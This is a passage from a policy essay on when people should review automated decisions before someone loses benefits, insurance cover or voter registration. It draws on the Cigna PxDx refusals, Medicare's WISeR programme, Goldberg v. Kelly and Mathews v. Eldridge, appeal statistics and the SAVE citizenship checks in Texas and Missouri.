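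The patients kept their insurance, so refusing to pay their claims was not strictly a revocation. But they had paid for cover and still received the bills. One, himself a doctor, owed $350 for a vitamin D test until an external reviewer found that he had needed it.

Cigna called the report biased and incomplete. It said that PxDx was simple sorting technology, not artificial intelligence, that it sped up payment for routine tests, and that it kept nobody from getting care, because the review took place after treatment. The point about technology is fair, since PxDx, as described, compares two codes, much as the program in Irene's case compares her pay with a limit.

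The rest of the reply does not explain the doctors' role. At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 refusals take doctors about 100 hours in total. Nobody can read a patient's notes at that speed, and a doctor would need the notes to find the symptom that justified an unusual test. If the codes are enough to decide the claim, a doctor's signature adds nothing, and Cigna could describe the refusal as automated and offer a quick appeal. Otherwise, the doctor has to open the file. An appeal alone would correct few mistakes, because Cigna expected only about 5% of patients to challenge such a refusal, according to ProPublica.

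The average does not prove that most of the refusals were wrong. Some pairs of codes may be so clearly outside a policy that a doctor who spent ten minutes on each claim would still refuse almost all of them.

### When the reviewer's employer gains from a refusal

Medicare, the US government's health insurance for older and some disabled people, began a programme in January 2026 that requires a clinician to make every refusal. The programme, called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model, runs in six states: Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Private technology companies use AI and other software to review requests for certain treatments that Medicare considers prone to waste, such as skin substitutes and implanted nerve stimulators. Like the Cigna case, WISeR concerns the use of cover that people already have, because the reviews determine whether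 Medicare will pay for a treatment.

Under the rules, software may help approve a request, but only an appropriately licensed clinician may refuse one. This is a sensible use of clinicians' scarce time because it directs them to the cases in which a patient could wrongly lose out. A doctor or hospital can also resubmit a refused request with more evidence and ask to discuss it with a clinician.

But Medicare pays the companies a share of the spending they prevent, so a company may earn more when its clinicians refuse doubtful requests than when they approve them. Medicare adjusts the payments for the quality of the companies' work and can audit the companies, which should discourage careless refusals but may not remove the pressure altogether. Without telling clinicians to refuse more, a company can set a quota that leaves them enough time to confirm the software's suggestion but not to look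 for reasons against it.

Requiring a clinician to decide does not prevent this, since Cigna's refusals also carried a doctor's name. A low rate of successful appeals would not show that the clinicians in WISeR are doing well either, because some patients and doctors will give up after a refusal. Medicare could learn more by paying independent clinicians to re-examine a random sample of refusals without knowing the first clinician's decision, and by comparing the six companies' error rates. If it based part of their payment on the result, a wrong refusal would also cost the company money.

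### The working conditions of a real review

In May 2026 the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) published its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*, which lists features that make human oversight more effective. The checklist is a self-assessment for EU institutions, not a legal test, and it contains no data on how much each feature helps. Most of its items concern reviewers' time, information and authority, and records of their work. The cases above suggest that the question reviewers are asked to answer should take priority over all of these.

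The EDPS wants supervisors' tasks to be clearly defined, communicated and documented. The identity check on the student records could have met that standard, because the staff knew what they had to do and did it well. But the definition also has to cover every condition that must be true before the loss is justified. An organisation can list these conditions and note which program or person establishes each one. In Patel's case, the list would have had no name next to the condition that his conduct was a reason to end his record. In Irene's case, the list would include whether the payroll entry is hers, whether she earned the €2,100 in March and whether €1,500 is still the limit.

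To give reviewers enough time, the EDPS recommends a maximum workload for each shift, no other duties during review, and breaks after demanding decisions. It does not specify how many minutes a review should take, and no single number would suit every question. An official can see in seconds that a child was born after a trip abroad, but may need half an hour to work out which months a late wage payment covers. An organisation can set the maximum workload by timing a few experienced reviewers on both easy and difficult files.

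Reviewers also need to see why the system reached its result. The EDPS asks for plain-language summaries of the reasoning and for decisions that people can trace to their grounds. That would help a reviewer find a mistake in the system's reasoning, but not a fact the system never had. To find a missing fact, the reviewer usually needs to be able to contact the person, as the Australian interviews show. The conversation works only if the person knows the accusation and feels safe enough to answer.

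Reviewers need software that lets them use the authority in their job description. According to the EDPS, the task description should explicitly mention the power to override the system, and the controls for doing so should be easy to reach. Reviewers should also be able to halt the entire system if they suspect a general fault, without risk of reprisal. This matters when the rule itself is wrong. An Australian official could have saved one person's payment by refusing to record a missed appointment, and could have protected everyone who came after if given the power to halt cancellations.

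The EDPS recommends recording and analysing every override. This alone would reveal little about the DHS division chief or the Cigna doctors, because people who approve everything leave no overrides to analyse. The checklist therefore also includes regular audits of a sample of decisions, for example 10%, covering different kinds of outcome. The usefulness of these audits depends on what the reviewers recorded.

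| What the reviewer needs | Weak evidence | Better evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The right question | A note that staff "reviewed" the case | A short written answer on each condition for the loss |
| Time | The number of staff | Cases per person per shift, and how long each file was open |
| Information | Access to the database | A list of the documents opened and any contact with the person |
| Authority | A senior job title | Cases in which a reviewer stopped a loss and the decision stood |

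Some of the better evidence of review is easy to fake. A reviewer can leave a file open without reading it, and an organisation that requires written reasons may get the same paragraph pasted into 300 files. Reasons are harder to fake if they have to mention a fact specific to the case, such as the dismissal of Patel's charge. An auditor can then check that fact against the file.

The EDPS adds that more than one person should independently check decisions with legal effects, and that an organisation should not deploy a system that needs frequent human correction to work properly. Both recommendations are reasonable, but an organisation that cannot give one reviewer enough time is unlikely to have enough for two. It would do better to flag fewer cases first.

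Under the checklist, organisations should also reconsider their human oversight whenever they update the system. In Australia, the law changed while the system stayed the same. An agency should therefore also revisit the reviewer's question after every change in the law, and make sure the screen has a button for each answer the law now allows.

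## Which cases should a person see before the right is lost?

An agency that cannot carefully review every flag has to choose which people get a review and which must rely on a letter or an appeal. American courts already have a way of thinking about that choice, from two Supreme Court cases of the 1970s in which people argued that an agency had to hear them before stopping their benefits.

### A hearing in one case, a letter in the other

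In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), 20 New Yorkers challenged how their city ended welfare payments. City staff already reviewed cases before payments stopped. A caseworker who doubted that someone still qualified first had to discuss it with them. If the doubts remained and a supervisor shared them, the recipient got a letter with the reasons. The recipient then had seven days to ask a higher official to review the file and could send that official a written statement. If the official agreed with the caseworker, payments stopped at once, and the recipient could speak at a hearing only afterwards.

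Up to three people could therefore examine a case before a recipient lost welfare. The Court still found the procedure unconstitutional, because recipients could not speak to the official who made the final decision or question the witnesses against them. It considered written statements unrealistic for most recipients, and it did not trust a caseworker who had gathered the evidence against someone to present that person's side. The city had to offer a hearing before ending benefits, with an impartial official who would give reasons, although the hearing could be much simpler than a trial. The Court's main argument was that someone who wrongly loses welfare loses "the very means by which to live while he waits".

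In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), by contrast, the U.S. Supreme Court held that the government could stop disability benefits without first holding an evidentiary hearing. Eldridge had received benefits since 1968, originally for chronic anxiety and back strain. In 1972 a state agency sent him a questionnaire, got reports from his doctor and a psychiatric consultant, and told him by letter that his disability seemed to have ended. He wrote back disputing one point and saying that the agency already had enough evidence. The agency then stopped his benefits. Two lower courts had agreed with him that he should have had a hearing first, as in *Goldberg*.

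The Supreme Court did not require a hearing before disability benefits were stopped. It set out three factors that American judges still weigh: what the person stands to lose; the risk of a wrongful loss under the existing procedure, and how much an extra safeguard would probably reduce it; and the government's interest, including the money and staff the safeguard would need. The Court expected a mistake to do less damage than in welfare, because disability benefits do not depend on financial need. It also thought a hearing would add less, because the decisions turned mostly on medical reports, which doctors can put in writing. Finally, it warned that the cost of hearings for everyone might in the end "come out of the pockets of the deserving".

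Justice Brennan, who had written the *Goldberg* opinion, dissented. He pointed out that after the payments stopped, a lender had foreclosed on the Eldridges' home, their furniture had been repossessed, and the parents and children were sleeping in one bed. The majority had deliberately looked at "the generality of cases, not the rare exceptions", and Eldridge may have been an exception. A court that writes one procedure for a whole programme has little alternative, but an agency that sorts flagged cases by computer can apply the same weighing to groups of similar cases, or even to single ones.

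### The weighing as arithmetic

Having an official review a flag before it takes effect prevents a wrongful loss only if the flag is wrong and the official notices. If 40% of similar flags are wrong and officials stop 60% of the wrong ones, the review has a 0.4 × 0.6, or 24%, chance of preventing a wrongful loss. The expected benefit of the review is that chance multiplied by the harm of a wrongful loss.

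On the other side are the official's time and the privacy that the claimant gives up. If the flag is correct, there are two further costs. The agency keeps paying an ineligible person while the file waits, and the official may mistakenly dismiss the flag, so that the payments go on for longer. Review before the loss is worthwhile when

chance the flag is wrong × catch rate × harm of a wrongful loss

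is greater than

staff cost + privacy cost + chance the flag is correct × (cost of the delay + wrongful release rate × cost of a wrongful release).

In an invented example, an official's time costs €20 per file. If the flag is correct, waiting for the review costs another €50 in payments that the agency never gets back. Officials also dismiss 5% of correct flags, and each of those mistakes costs €1,000 before someone finds it, which averages €50 per correct flag. Leaving privacy aside, the average review then costs €20 + 0.6 × (€50 + €50), or €80. Since 24 reviews in 100 prevent a wrongful loss, each loss prevented costs about €333. The review is worth doing if sparing someone a wrongful loss is worth more than €333 plus the privacy of the roughly four people whose files the official opened.

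The harm is the first factor in *Mathews*, the chance of error and the catch rate together make up the second, and most of the burdens of review fall under the third. Privacy fits less neatly. The Court weighed the individual's interests against the government's, but a reviewer who reads Irene's bank statements intrudes on the privacy of the person the review is meant to protect.

An agency can look up its staff costs, but it has to measure the chance of error and the catch rate. Ho and colleagues argue that it has a legal duty to do so. They read *Mathews* as implying that an agency must know whether a human or an automated system creates the greater risk of wrongful loss, and that adopting AI without finding out probably violates due process. They apply the same scrutiny to human decisions, noting that in 2023 state agencies handled nearly half of their refusals of food aid improperly or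 without adequate notice. That figure includes faulty notices, so the share of people wrongly refused must be lower, but an agency still cannot assume that its officials make few mistakes.

### The price of a day without money

The harm of a wrongful loss depends heavily on how long it lasts. A simple estimate multiplies the harm per day by the days until correction and adds any lasting damage, such as an eviction. If going without the allowance does €8 of harm a day and an appeal takes 60 days, the total is €480, and the average review in the example is worth its cost. If the agency corrects mistakes within two weeks, the harm is €112 and the review is not worth its cost. Fast correction can therefore replace some review, provided that the agency bases its estimate on actual waiting times, not official ones. In *Goldberg*, New York's rules required a hearing within 10 working days of a request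 and a decision within another 12, but officials conceded that they did not keep to these limits. When the Court decided *Mathews*, people waited more than a year after their benefits ended for a decision following a hearing.

The harm per day is also rarely constant. According to 1965 figures that the U.S. Supreme Court cited in *Mathews*, disabled workers' families had median savings of $940 and a median income of $2,836 a year. A typical family could therefore replace its income for about four months and would have run out of money well before the hearing. A claimant with no savings is in trouble as soon as rent is due. A voter whom officials remove from the roll in March and restore in June loses nothing if there was no election in between, but if there was one in May, no later correction can give the vote back.

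Other parts of the calculation cannot be priced. Economists can estimate what a city spends on shelter after an eviction, but that figure leaves out the harm to the family. There is also no market price for having a stranger read one's medical letters. An agency that enters only the figures it has will treat these harms as zero. This will usually bias the calculation against review, because the agency's own budget covers staff time and overpayments, while the expense of evictions falls on someone else's. Leaving these harms in their own units is more honest. An agency can count how many files its officials open for each wrongful loss they prevent, and defend that number in public.

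Justice Black, dissenting in *Goldberg*, warned of a harm that a calculation for a single flag can't include. He predicted that if removing people from the rolls became slow and expensive, officials would investigate more thoroughly before admitting anyone, and people in need would stay destitute while they waited. He offered no evidence for this, but the incentive is real, and every applicant would also lose some privacy to the extra investigation.

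### An invented batch of 10,000 flags

Suppose a benefits agency's system raises 10,000 flags, of which 4,000 are wrong, and reviewers stop 60% of the wrong flags they see. The system also gives each flag a confidence score, and the lower-scoring half contains 3,200 of the wrong flags.

| Who reviews what | Files opened | Wrongful losses prevented | Wrongful losses remaining | Files per loss prevented |
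|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody reviews | 0 | 0 | 4,000 | – |
| Officials review everything | 10,000 | 2,400 | 1,600 | 4.2 |
| Officials review the least certain half | 5,000 | 1,920 | 2,080 | 2.6 |
| Officials review a random half | 5,000 | 1,200 | 2,800 | 4.2 |

If the agency reviews only the least certain half of cases, it keeps 80% of the benefit of reviewing them all, with half the work, and no reviewer reads the other 5,000 people's papers. But 480 more people lose something they were entitled to than under full review.

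The average of 4.2 files per person protected combines two very different halves. Extending review to the more certain half means opening another 5,000 files to protect those 480 people, or 10.4 files per person. With the invented costs above, preventing a wrongful loss costs about €146 in the uncertain half and €1,083 in the more certain half. If a wrongful loss does €8 of harm a day, review of the uncertain half costs less than the harm it prevents once corrections take longer than about 18 days. For the more certain half, that threshold is about 135 days, and it is longer still if reviewers catch fewer mistakes there because the records look more convincing.

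An agency should sometimes review cases from the confident half, because confidence measures only the first term of the rule, the chance that a flag is wrong. Suppose one flag has a 20% chance of being wrong and would cost a family €5,000 by ending its housing support, while another has a 50% chance of being wrong and would do €200 of harm by cutting a payment. If reviewers are equally likely to catch either error, reviewing the first flag is worth ten times as much. To rank cases by harm, an agency might want to know who is ill, in debt or caring for a child, which would mean collecting more private information about everyone. It can avoid much of this by ranking types of loss instead, for example by reviewing every termination before any small reduction.

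The catch rate can also differ between cases. Reviewing an uncertain flag is a poor use of an official's time if the official has no better evidence than the program. It makes more sense then to write to the claimant.

### Confident and wrong

The result in the example depends on the wrong flags being concentrated among the cases where the system is least sure. If the uncertain half contained only 1,200 of them, reviewers would prevent 720 wrongful losses and open 6.9 files for each loss prevented, so the agency would do better choosing files at random.

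A mistaken flag can easily get a high confidence score. A plain database match has no such score, so an agency has to invent one, perhaps from how closely the names agree or how far the income exceeds the limit. Two women called Irene Walsh with the same date of birth would match exactly and get a high score. Every flag produced by an outdated income limit would also get a high score, as long as the payroll figures were clear.

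Scores from language models have their own problems. Yorke (2026), in *Beyond accuracy*, used GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to assign one of 21 policy topics to each of 1,200 questions that British MPs had asked the prime minister. Human coders had already labelled the questions. Yorke compared eight reasonable setups, which agreed with the human labels 68% to 70% of the time, and applied the same rule to all of them, that a person should review any answer with a score below 0.99.

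The rule sent between 0.9% and 41.0% of the answers to review, depending on the set-up. Under the default set-up it selected 36%, and accuracy among the rest was 84%, compared with 70% overall. These figures imply that the rule sorted usefully, since the selected answers contained about two-thirds of the labels that disagreed with the human coders. But when the model wrote out its reasoning before answering, nearly every score was close to one, whether or not the answer matched the human label, so the rule found almost none of the disagreements. This is probably because Yorke read the score at a point in the text that could come before the final answer. An agency could make the same mistake without noticing, because its reviewers would just see a short queue.

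Versions of one model tend to share its errors, so sending a case to a person only when the versions disagree can miss mistakes. In the same experiment, the eight set-ups disagreed on 24% of the questions. On 191 of the remaining 908, they all gave the same answer but the human coders gave a different one. Those 191 are about half of the default set-up's apparent errors. Some may be the coders' mistakes, because a question about a women's refuge, for example, can reasonably belong under crime or social welfare.

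The agency can address this problem by having officials also review a random sample of the high-confidence flags. In the original example, a sample of 200 from the high-confidence half would contain about 32 wrong flags, compared with about 112 if the scores were as misleading as in the second version. If the agency waited for the result, it would find out how reliable the scores were before the other 4,800 people in that half lost anything.

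### How much can an appeal put right?

When nobody reviews a case before the right is lost, agencies and companies usually point to the right of appeal. US health insurers publish unusually good figures on how people use it. The figures below, like the Cigna case, concern refusals to cover or pay for care. Medicare Advantage consists of private insurance plans within Medicare, and prior authorization is the approval an insurer requires before treatment. HealthCare.gov is the federal market for individual insurance. The last column is the product of the two before it.

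| Refusals | Share appealed | Share of appeals that succeeded | Share of all refusals overturned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage, prior authorization, 2024 | 11.5% | 81% | 9% |
| Medicare Advantage, admission to skilled nursing facilities, June 2024 | 18% | 95% | 17% |
| Traditional Medicare, prior authorization, 2022 | 6.4% | 29% | 2% |
| HealthCare.gov plans, in-network claims, 2024 | 0.3% | 34% | 0.1% |

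The first and third rows come from *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) by KFF, an American health policy research organisation. The second comes from the health department inspector general's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (HHS OIG, 2026), and the fourth from KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026). In every row, most people did not appeal. On HealthCare.gov, insurers refused about 85 million claims and received roughly 263,000 appeals. Many refusals were for reasons a patient may not need to contest, such as duplicate claims or missing information. But some people also don't appeal because they don't know they can. In a 2023 survey that KFF cites, 40% of insured people believed they had a legal right to take a refusal to an outside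 body, and 51% were unsure.

The 81% in the first row covers only refusals that patients appealed, so it doesn't show what share of all refusals were wrong. Patients are more likely to appeal when the treatment matters, the mistake is obvious and a doctor is willing to help. Many also send documents that were missing from the first request, so an insurer can be right to refuse on the original file and right to approve later. A refusal that nobody contested may still have been wrong. Even if every successful appeal exposed a mistake and every failed one confirmed a correct decision, the 2024 figures would be compatible with any error rate from 9% to 98% for all refusals.

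To narrow that down, someone has to examine refusals that nobody appealed. The HHS inspector general did this in *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022). Coding experts and doctors re-examined a random sample of 250 refusals that 15 large Medicare Advantage insurers issued in the first week of June 2019. They estimated that 13% of the refused requests met Medicare's coverage rules, according to the American Hospital Association (2022). That same year, more than 80% of appeals succeeded.

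The two figures are compatible. In 2019 patients and doctors appealed 7.5% of refusals, so insurers overturned about 6% of all refusals. If 13% were wrong, appeals corrected fewer than half of the mistakes, and fewer still if some of the successful appeals depended on new documents. The exact share is uncertain because the sample was small and covered only one week. But thousands of wrongful refusals can go uncorrected even when the error rate is low and the success rate on appeal is very high.

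Success rates also depend on the rules for appeals. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that in 2025 large insurers overturned 67% of appealed refusals in Medicare Advantage, 47% in Medicaid plans and 43% on HealthCare.gov. The Medicare Advantage rate may be higher because any refusal the insurer upholds on appeal automatically goes to an independent reviewer, which may encourage insurers to look harder or give in sooner. The higher rate therefore doesn't necessarily mean that their first decisions were worse. Even within one programme, some overturn rates for admission to inpatient rehabilitation facilities ranged from 14% to 86%, according to AHA's summary of another inspector general's study.

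The Court in *Mathews* faced the same problem. Eldridge's supporters pointed out that 58.6% of decisions appealed beyond the first stage were reversed. Among all negative decisions, the reversal rate was 12.2%, or 3.3% without the cases that the agency itself corrected at the first stage, typically within two months. The Court rightly distrusted all three figures, partly because claimants could submit new evidence and about a third of the appealed cases involved a fresh medical examination. Yet it called the 12.2% an overall error rate, even though a reversal rate leaves out people who were still disabled but never appealed or gave up partway.

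People who have just lost their income may be especially likely to give up on appealing. In *Goldberg*, the U.S. Supreme Court observed that someone struggling to find the means to live each day is less able to take on the welfare bureaucracy. When an agency revokes benefits first and relies on appeals to correct mistakes, the loss itself makes a correction less likely.

### A letter before the loss

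A notice period lets people respond before their payments stop. *Due Process in Work Issue Cases* (2025), part of the US Social Security Administration's staff manual, covers people on disability benefits who appear to be earning too much. Before ending the benefit, staff must send a personal letter that names the employer, the period and the average monthly earnings, lists the work reports they evaluated and explains the finding in plain language. The recipient has 10 days to respond, plus five for mail delivery, and can usually get 10 more to obtain evidence.

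A letter like this would help Irene. If it named a restaurant where she had never worked, she would know immediately that the agency had confused her with someone else. She could also decide for herself which papers to send.

The process is weakest when people don't reply to the letter. SSA tells its staff not to follow up with them, and to process the decision after 15 days. Some who don't reply know they no longer qualify, but those who never saw the letter are also unlikely to appeal later.

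Prior review protects people who do not respond, so it works best alongside a letter. In the invented batch, suppose that half of the 4,000 wrongly flagged people reply with enough evidence to keep their payments. Officials then review the cases of everyone who has not replied. They have only the agency's own records, so they catch 30% of the remaining wrong flags instead of 60%. That protects another 600 people, for a total of 2,600. Reviewing all 10,000 files without writing to anyone would protect 2,400. Phoning people whose loss would be severe might protect more.

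Waiting costs money too. If each of the 6,000 ineligible people draws €10 a day for 15 days and never repays it, the notice period costs €900,000, or €450 for each of the 2,000 wrongful losses that the replies prevent, compared with €333 for prior review in the earlier example. The cost per prevented loss is lower if the agency recovers some of the money, and far lower when most of the flags are wrong.

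### When the agency should act first

Sometimes even a short wait is too dangerous. In *Goldberg*, the U.S. Supreme Court acknowledged a long line of cases that let officials act first and hold a hearing later because delay threatened the public. Officials had seized food unfit to eat and a mislabelled vitamin product before hearing from the owners. Under the rule above, the harm from delay in such cases is very high.

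The harm that waiting for a review would allow can justify acting on flags that are usually wrong. Suppose a company's security system flags an employee's account because someone has logged in from another country. In 95% of cases the employee is on holiday, and an hour without access does €30 of harm. In the other 5%, a thief is copying customer records and will cause €50,000 of damage within the hour. Locking the account immediately avoids €2,500 of expected damage and causes about €29 of expected harm. The same figures do not justify dismissing the employee without a review, because a dismissal does much more harm and can wait for one.

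Suspected benefit fraud is a harder case. Justice Black objected that after *Goldberg* the government would have to keep paying people who had deliberately cheated and could never repay the money. He was right about the cost, and the majority accepted that the state would probably not recover the money. But a dishonest claimant usually draws the same amount per week as an honest one, so suspicion of fraud does not in itself make delay more expensive. Delay does become more expensive when the losses can grow, as when a clinic bills for invented patients or a gang files new claims every day. In those cases, an agency has good reason to block new payments at once, while giving existing claimants time to reply.

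An organisation that must act immediately can limit the damage with a short suspension that ends automatically unless a person confirms it. This gives the organisation a reason to hire enough reviewers, whereas an open-ended suspension lets it save money by reviewing slowly. The limit must also cover renewals, or the system can keep someone suspended by flagging them again every 48 hours. For couriers on delivery platforms in the EU, even a suspension this short would require a human decision.

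Whether a suspension can be fully undone depends on what happens while it is in force. Two days without access to a work account may only delay a report, unless a tender is due on one of those days. If an agency puts a hold on a monthly benefit and officials resolve it before the next payment date, an eligible claimant loses no money and an ineligible one receives no further payment. If the housing agency ran its payroll match the day after it paid Irene, it would have almost a month to write to her, wait for an answer and have an official review the file before the next payment was due.

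## What extra personal data does a review demand?

An official who reviews Irene's file in that month needs evidence to check the flag against. Her payslips for December to March would probably settle the question, but they may also show her sick days, her union dues and a court-ordered deduction for an old debt, none of which the agency needs to know.

### Accurate, yet no more than necessary

Article 5 of the GDPR requires both data minimisation and accuracy, and the accuracy rule means an organisation must take every reasonable step to correct or erase wrong data. The housing agency may break the accuracy rule if it ends Irene's allowance because of a single payroll entry, but it probably breaks the minimisation rule if it demands a year of bank statements from everyone its program flags.

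The two rules conflict less than they seem to, because Article 5 also requires data to be adequate for their purpose. An agency can therefore break the minimisation rule by holding too little, and a single figure is weak evidence for taking away someone's rent money. How much more the agency may ask for depends on what it wants to find out. Almost any document is somewhat relevant to whether Irene is still eligible, but if the agency only wants to know in which months she earned the €2,100, it can justify asking for little more than four payslips. However, the official can only find out whether a document was necessary by reading it.

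Irene can also use the accuracy rule to gain time. Under Article 18, if she disputes the payroll entry, she can ask the agency to restrict its use until it has checked whether the entry is right. The agency could then store the entry but generally not act on it, although there are exceptions, such as for important public interests. She can gain time this way only if she learns of the entry before the agency stops the payment, so the right is far more useful to her with a notice period.

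The Privacy Act of 1974 places similar duties on US federal agencies. Judge Sooknanan (2026) summarised them in *League of Women Voters v. U.S. Department of Homeland Security*, a federal trial court ruling on voter checks. Agencies must keep records accurate, relevant, timely and complete enough to be fair to the person. When information could count against someone, they must get it from that person as far as practicable. They may not pass records to another agency without the person's consent unless an exception applies, such as a use compatible with the original purpose.

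Under a 1988 amendment, agencies generally may not cut a federal benefit payment because of a computer match until they have independently verified the result and notified the person. Congress wrote this protection for benefits, and it does not clearly extend to voters.

### How an immigration database came to cover most voters

The Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements system (SAVE) dates from 1986, when Congress wanted agencies to check the immigration status of noncitizens who applied for benefits. For nearly four decades it mainly searched the immigration records of DHS and its predecessor, one person at a time, using a number the department had assigned to that person. Most citizens born in the United States have no such number, so SAVE could not verify them.

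In March 2025 President Trump ordered DHS to give election officials access to systems for checking voters' citizenship. Two months later, DHS linked SAVE to the records of the Social Security Administration (SSA), which cover most Americans, and let states upload entire voter lists. The courts describe the system as a chain of database matches rather than AI.

*League of Women Voters v. United States Department of Homeland Security* (2026), an order from the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, describes how voters' data move between agencies. A state sends DHS each voter's name, date of birth and full or partial Social Security number. DHS passes these to the Social Security Administration (SSA), which reports whether each item matches its records. SSA also indicates whether the person is a citizen, was born abroad or has died, and may add the state or country of birth.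 If the state sent only part of the Social Security number, such as the last four digits, and SSA finds a match, SSA gives DHS all nine digits for DHS's own records, including digits the state may not know. DHS then reports a result to the state.

Some of these searches include a human check. If SSA's records suggest that a voter is not a citizen, and the state or SSA can supply the person's DHS number, SAVE searches further federal systems and someone reviews the responses. Without that number, the automated search stops and the state receives a request for more information. State election officials usually don't have the number, as Sooknanan points out, so they can then only ask the voter for proof of citizenship.

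The main source of error is that many immigrants get a Social Security number years before they become citizens and have no duty to tell SSA when they do. SSA's citizenship records can therefore be good enough for running Social Security but too out of date for checking a voter roll. SSA warned of this, and DHS wrote in its own privacy documents that gaps in accuracy could cause false results. One member of the League of Women Voters, a civic group that sued over the system, tried and failed to correct their SSA record before an election.

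The government told the Supreme Court that, by September 2026, SAVE had verified more than 65 million voters in 26 states and flagged 28,635 as potential noncitizens (NPR, *The Supreme Court revives a controversial data system for citizenship checks*, 2026). That is one flag for about every 2,270 people whose details the states sent. The states shared nearly all of this data before anyone reviewed a case.

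### Texas and the papers it already had

Texas uploaded its whole list of more than 18 million voters to SAVE and announced in October 2025 that the system had identified 2,724 potential noncitizens. The secretary of state's office sent their names to the counties, which run voter registration, without first checking them against Department of Public Safety (DPS) files. DPS issues driving licences and keeps copies of the citizenship and immigration papers applicants show. A spokesperson told ProPublica and The Texas Tribune that the secretary of state's office had not reviewed SAVE's findings because it was not an investigative agency.

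Counties could make their own enquiries, but many wrote to the voters and asked for proof of citizenship. Under Texas law, a county must cancel the registration of anyone who does not respond within 30 days. Some counties also checked DPS's files, and others waited for clearer instructions. The results that ProPublica and The Texas Tribune collected from six counties vary widely.

| Texas county | Voters flagged | Confirmed as citizens |
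|---|---|---|
| Travis | 97 | 11 |
| Denton | 84 | 12 |
| Moore | 11 | 6 |
| Potter | 9 | 3 |
| Duval | 3 | 3 |
| Erath | 3 | 2 |

Across the 97 counties that had done some checking and supplied data, more than 5% of the flagged voters turned out to be citizens. This is a minimum, because citizens who ignored the letter are not counted as errors. In Denton County, 12 people proved their citizenship, and another 14 had stated on their registration forms that they were not citizens but were registered by staff by mistake. Nobody established the status of the other 58, so the share of wrong flags in the county could be anywhere from 14% to 83%. The elections administrator followed the state's instructions and removed everyone who had not sent proof by the deadline, although he suspected that most of them were citizens.

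Travis County, which includes Austin, did more research before writing to anyone. Its court filing (Travis County, 2026) reports that 26 of its 97 flagged voters had a code in their records showing that they had registered at DPS, where they would have had to show proof of citizenship. Another 39 had registered elsewhere but held driving licences, so the state had already screened them against DPS's files. These figures suggest more mistakes in the list than the documents eventually showed. DPS's papers allowed the county to confirm at least 11 people on the list as citizens, the same number that journalists had reported.

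Another 20 people had registered to vote after their last dealings with DPS. They might have shown a green card at the licence office, become citizens the next year and registered at the ceremony. DPS's files could neither clear them nor confirm that SAVE was right.

It took the county almost seven weeks to get this information. It first asked the secretary of state's office, which referred it to DPS. DPS replied that it did not verify citizenship for county registrars. If a voter had received a letter on the day the county first asked, the 30-day deadline would have passed before the state produced the papers. In May 2026 the secretary of state's office asked DPS to check all 2,724 people, and DPS finished in about six weeks. In August the state told counties to reinstate voters who had already proved their citizenship to DPS, The Texas Tribune reported. The state did not yet know how many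 there were.

The state elections director also said that most of SAVE's data agreed with DPS's. That is some evidence in SAVE's favour, but the two sources can be out of date for the same reason. In an April letter to federal officials, described by The Texas Tribune, the secretary of state had said that some licence records no longer showed a voter's current status.

Voting rights groups and several voters sued Texas in March. Their *Complaint* (2026) argues that the state should have consulted its own records before starting a purge. There is a privacy reason to do so as well as an accuracy one. Under the state's agreement with DHS, a county that receives proof of citizenship must send a copy to the secretary of state, who passes it to US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), the part of DHS that runs SAVE. A citizen who sends in a passport to stay on the roll is therefore also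 sending it to the immigration authorities, and the head of USCIS's verification division has said that DHS considers flagged voters for criminal investigation. The 11 people in Travis County whom DPS's files cleared did not need to send proof of citizenship.

### More data and fewer wrong flags in Missouri

Missouri began more cautiously, by searching for about 6,000 voters whom it had some reason to doubt. But it told counties to bar the flagged voters from voting while it checked the results. Brianna Lennon, the clerk of Boone County, received 74 names. The second was a man whom one of her staff had helped register at his naturalisation ceremony. His registration form, which bore the staff member's initials, was more up to date than the federal records.

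In January 2026 Missouri sent shorter lists. Boone County's fell from 74 names to 33, and St. Louis County's from 691 to 133. When the state asked why SAVE's result for one voter had changed, USCIS replied that it had gained access to passport data between the two searches. ProPublica and The Texas Tribune could not establish what had caused the other corrections. If passport data explain many of them, hundreds of people in St. Louis County regained the right to vote because DHS connected another database.

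This is the strongest case for sharing more data, and data minimisation is not a good reply to it, because a check with too little data had already barred these people from voting. A better objection is that the state barred them before checking further. After the first search, it could have requested the extra records for the 691 people and let them keep their right to vote until it had an answer. It would then have needed passport data on very few people. Connecting the database for everyone makes the same information searchable for voters whose citizenship nobody has questioned.

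### What the courts have decided about SAVE

On 22 June 2026, Sooknanan ruled the widened system unlawful and set it aside. She found that it disclosed Social Security numbers and related records that the Social Security Act makes confidential, and that agencies were sharing personal data without the consent the Privacy Act requires. DHS and SSA had also launched the system without the public notice and comment period required by the Privacy Act. DHS acknowledged in internal documents that the changes were not in compliance.

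The judge did not decide the claims that the records were too inaccurate to satisfy the Privacy Act, because the other claims were enough. Her ruling therefore gives much more guidance on when agencies may combine data than on how accurate the result must be before a state acts on it. She accepted that unlawful disclosure can be an injury even if the person doesn't lose the vote. On that reasoning, unlawful disclosure through SAVE can injure citizens even when the system correctly confirms their citizenship.

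The government argued that the states, not DHS, decide whom to remove. The D.C. Circuit was not persuaded, since states use SAVE because they expect its results to inform their decisions. It voted two to one on 4 September against suspending the ruling during the appeal, largely because the government had raised its main arguments too late.

Three weeks later, the Supreme Court put the June ruling on hold until the appeals are over in *Department of Homeland Security v. League of Women Voters* (2026), with three justices dissenting. The stay lets states use the system in the meantime but does not settle whether the data sharing is lawful. The majority reasoned that the June ruling stopped the government from helping states with individual inquiries before the midterm elections. Federal law bans systematic removals in the 90 days before a federal election but allows individual ones. According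 to NPR, Justice Jackson objected in her dissent that the majority had not considered the harm to recently naturalised citizens, who might lose their registration or have to prove their citizenship before voting.

### Asking people or looking them up

From January 2027, a US federal law passed in 2025 will require many adults on Medicaid health insurance to show that they work, study or volunteer for at least 80 hours a month, earn a minimum income or qualify for an exemption. States can ask them for payslips and doctors' letters, or check payroll databases and the state's own records.

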